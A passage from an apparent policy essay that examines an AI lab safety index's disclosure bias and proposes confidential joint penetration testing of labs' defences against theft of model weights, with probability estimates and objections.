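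The index partly rewards companies for disclosure. One of its six domains is information sharing, which includes an indicator for whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. Five of the nine companies did. Leaving this domain out does not change the order of the top three companies. Converting the other five letter grades into numbers and averaging them gives Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 2.0 and Google DeepMind 1.8.

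But disclosure affects the other domains too, because the experts can grade only what they can see. The Institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that fall was due to worse safety and how much to xAI disclosing less.

The scores are reasonable evidence of which companies publish detailed policies and answer questions, but the ranking should barely change a reader's view of which company could best stop a thief.

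### Testing several labs in secret

Anthropic could not have objected to the December placing in the same way if one body had tested both labs from the inside. Labs won't show their defences to rivals or the public, but they might show them to a body that publishes almost nothing.

1. The labs pay into a common fund, and the body chooses its own testers.
2. Every lab agrees to the publication rule in advance. No lab can withdraw after seeing its result, and the body names any lab that declines to take part.
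3. The same two teams attack every lab within a few months, with the same budget, the same starting access and a dummy file in place of the weights. Each team takes the labs in a different order, because attackers learn from earlier targets.
4. Each lab receives its own full report. The detailed notes stay on that lab's premises.
5. The public learns only which labs passed, and what attacker the test represented.

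The body needs legal backing and good intelligence about real attackers. With the classified threat assessments that Rosen wants governments to share, it could apply the same secret methods to every lab without revealing them to any. Legislators could make participation compulsory. The Future of Life Institute says Illinois's SB 315 already includes independent audit requirements, but the institute's panel warned that such laws matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously.

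The body could publish a ranking instead of a pass mark, but this would be less useful, because one lab would come first even if every lab lost the dummy file.

Luck also distorts rankings, and it would mostly determine the order of several similar labs in a table. On the earlier assumptions, a strong lab survives a full test 70 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent. If each takes one test, the strong lab does better 63 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9) and the weak lab 3 per cent, and otherwise they tie. But if their chances of surviving are 60 and 50 per cent, the stronger lab does better 30 per cent of the time and the weaker one 20 per cent.

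### Objections to a joint test

Labs might prepare for the test without becoming more secure. They could put extra guards on duty during the attack, or fix only the routes the testers used last time. The body can reduce this by keeping the dates secret and changing the routes. If it picks four of ten routes at random each round, a lab that leaves one route open has a 60 per cent chance of going undetected in one round, but only a 22 per cent chance of going undetected in three rounds in a row. All the labs should face the same four routes in a given round, or the results won't be comparable.

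A more worrying objection is that the results would show thieves which lab to attack. Suppose a gang's attempt to steal model weights would succeed 5 per cent of the time at each of four labs and 40 per cent of the time at a fifth. If the gang picked one of the five at random, it would succeed 12 per cent of the time, but a published ranking would let it pick the weakest lab and raise its chance to 40 per cent.

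Publishing only the names of labs that pass doesn't solve this, because when four out of five pass, everyone can work out which one failed. Delaying publication helps more. The body could tell the failing lab and its regulator at once, allow six months for repairs, test again, and only then publish. If the repairs cut that lab's risk to 10 per cent, a gang that targets it does worse than a gang choosing at random did before. Deciding whether to publish is harder if the lab still fails after six months, but by then its customers and regulator have a strong claim to know.

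Someone who stole the body's own files could also use them to plan thefts from every lab. Keeping the notes at each lab limits the damage from a break-in at the body. The testers would still know what they found, though, and a foreign agency could try to recruit them, which is a good reason to keep the teams small.

Finally, labs might all stop improving once they pass. If customers see five passes, no lab gains anything by doing better, and a kind of attack the testers overlooked could work against all five. A pass should therefore expire within a year, and the body should make the test harder as attackers' tools improve. In each round, it could also send a new team with different methods to one lab picked at random. If that team gets the dummy file out by a route nobody had tried, the body should suspend every lab's pass until it has tried that route on all of them.
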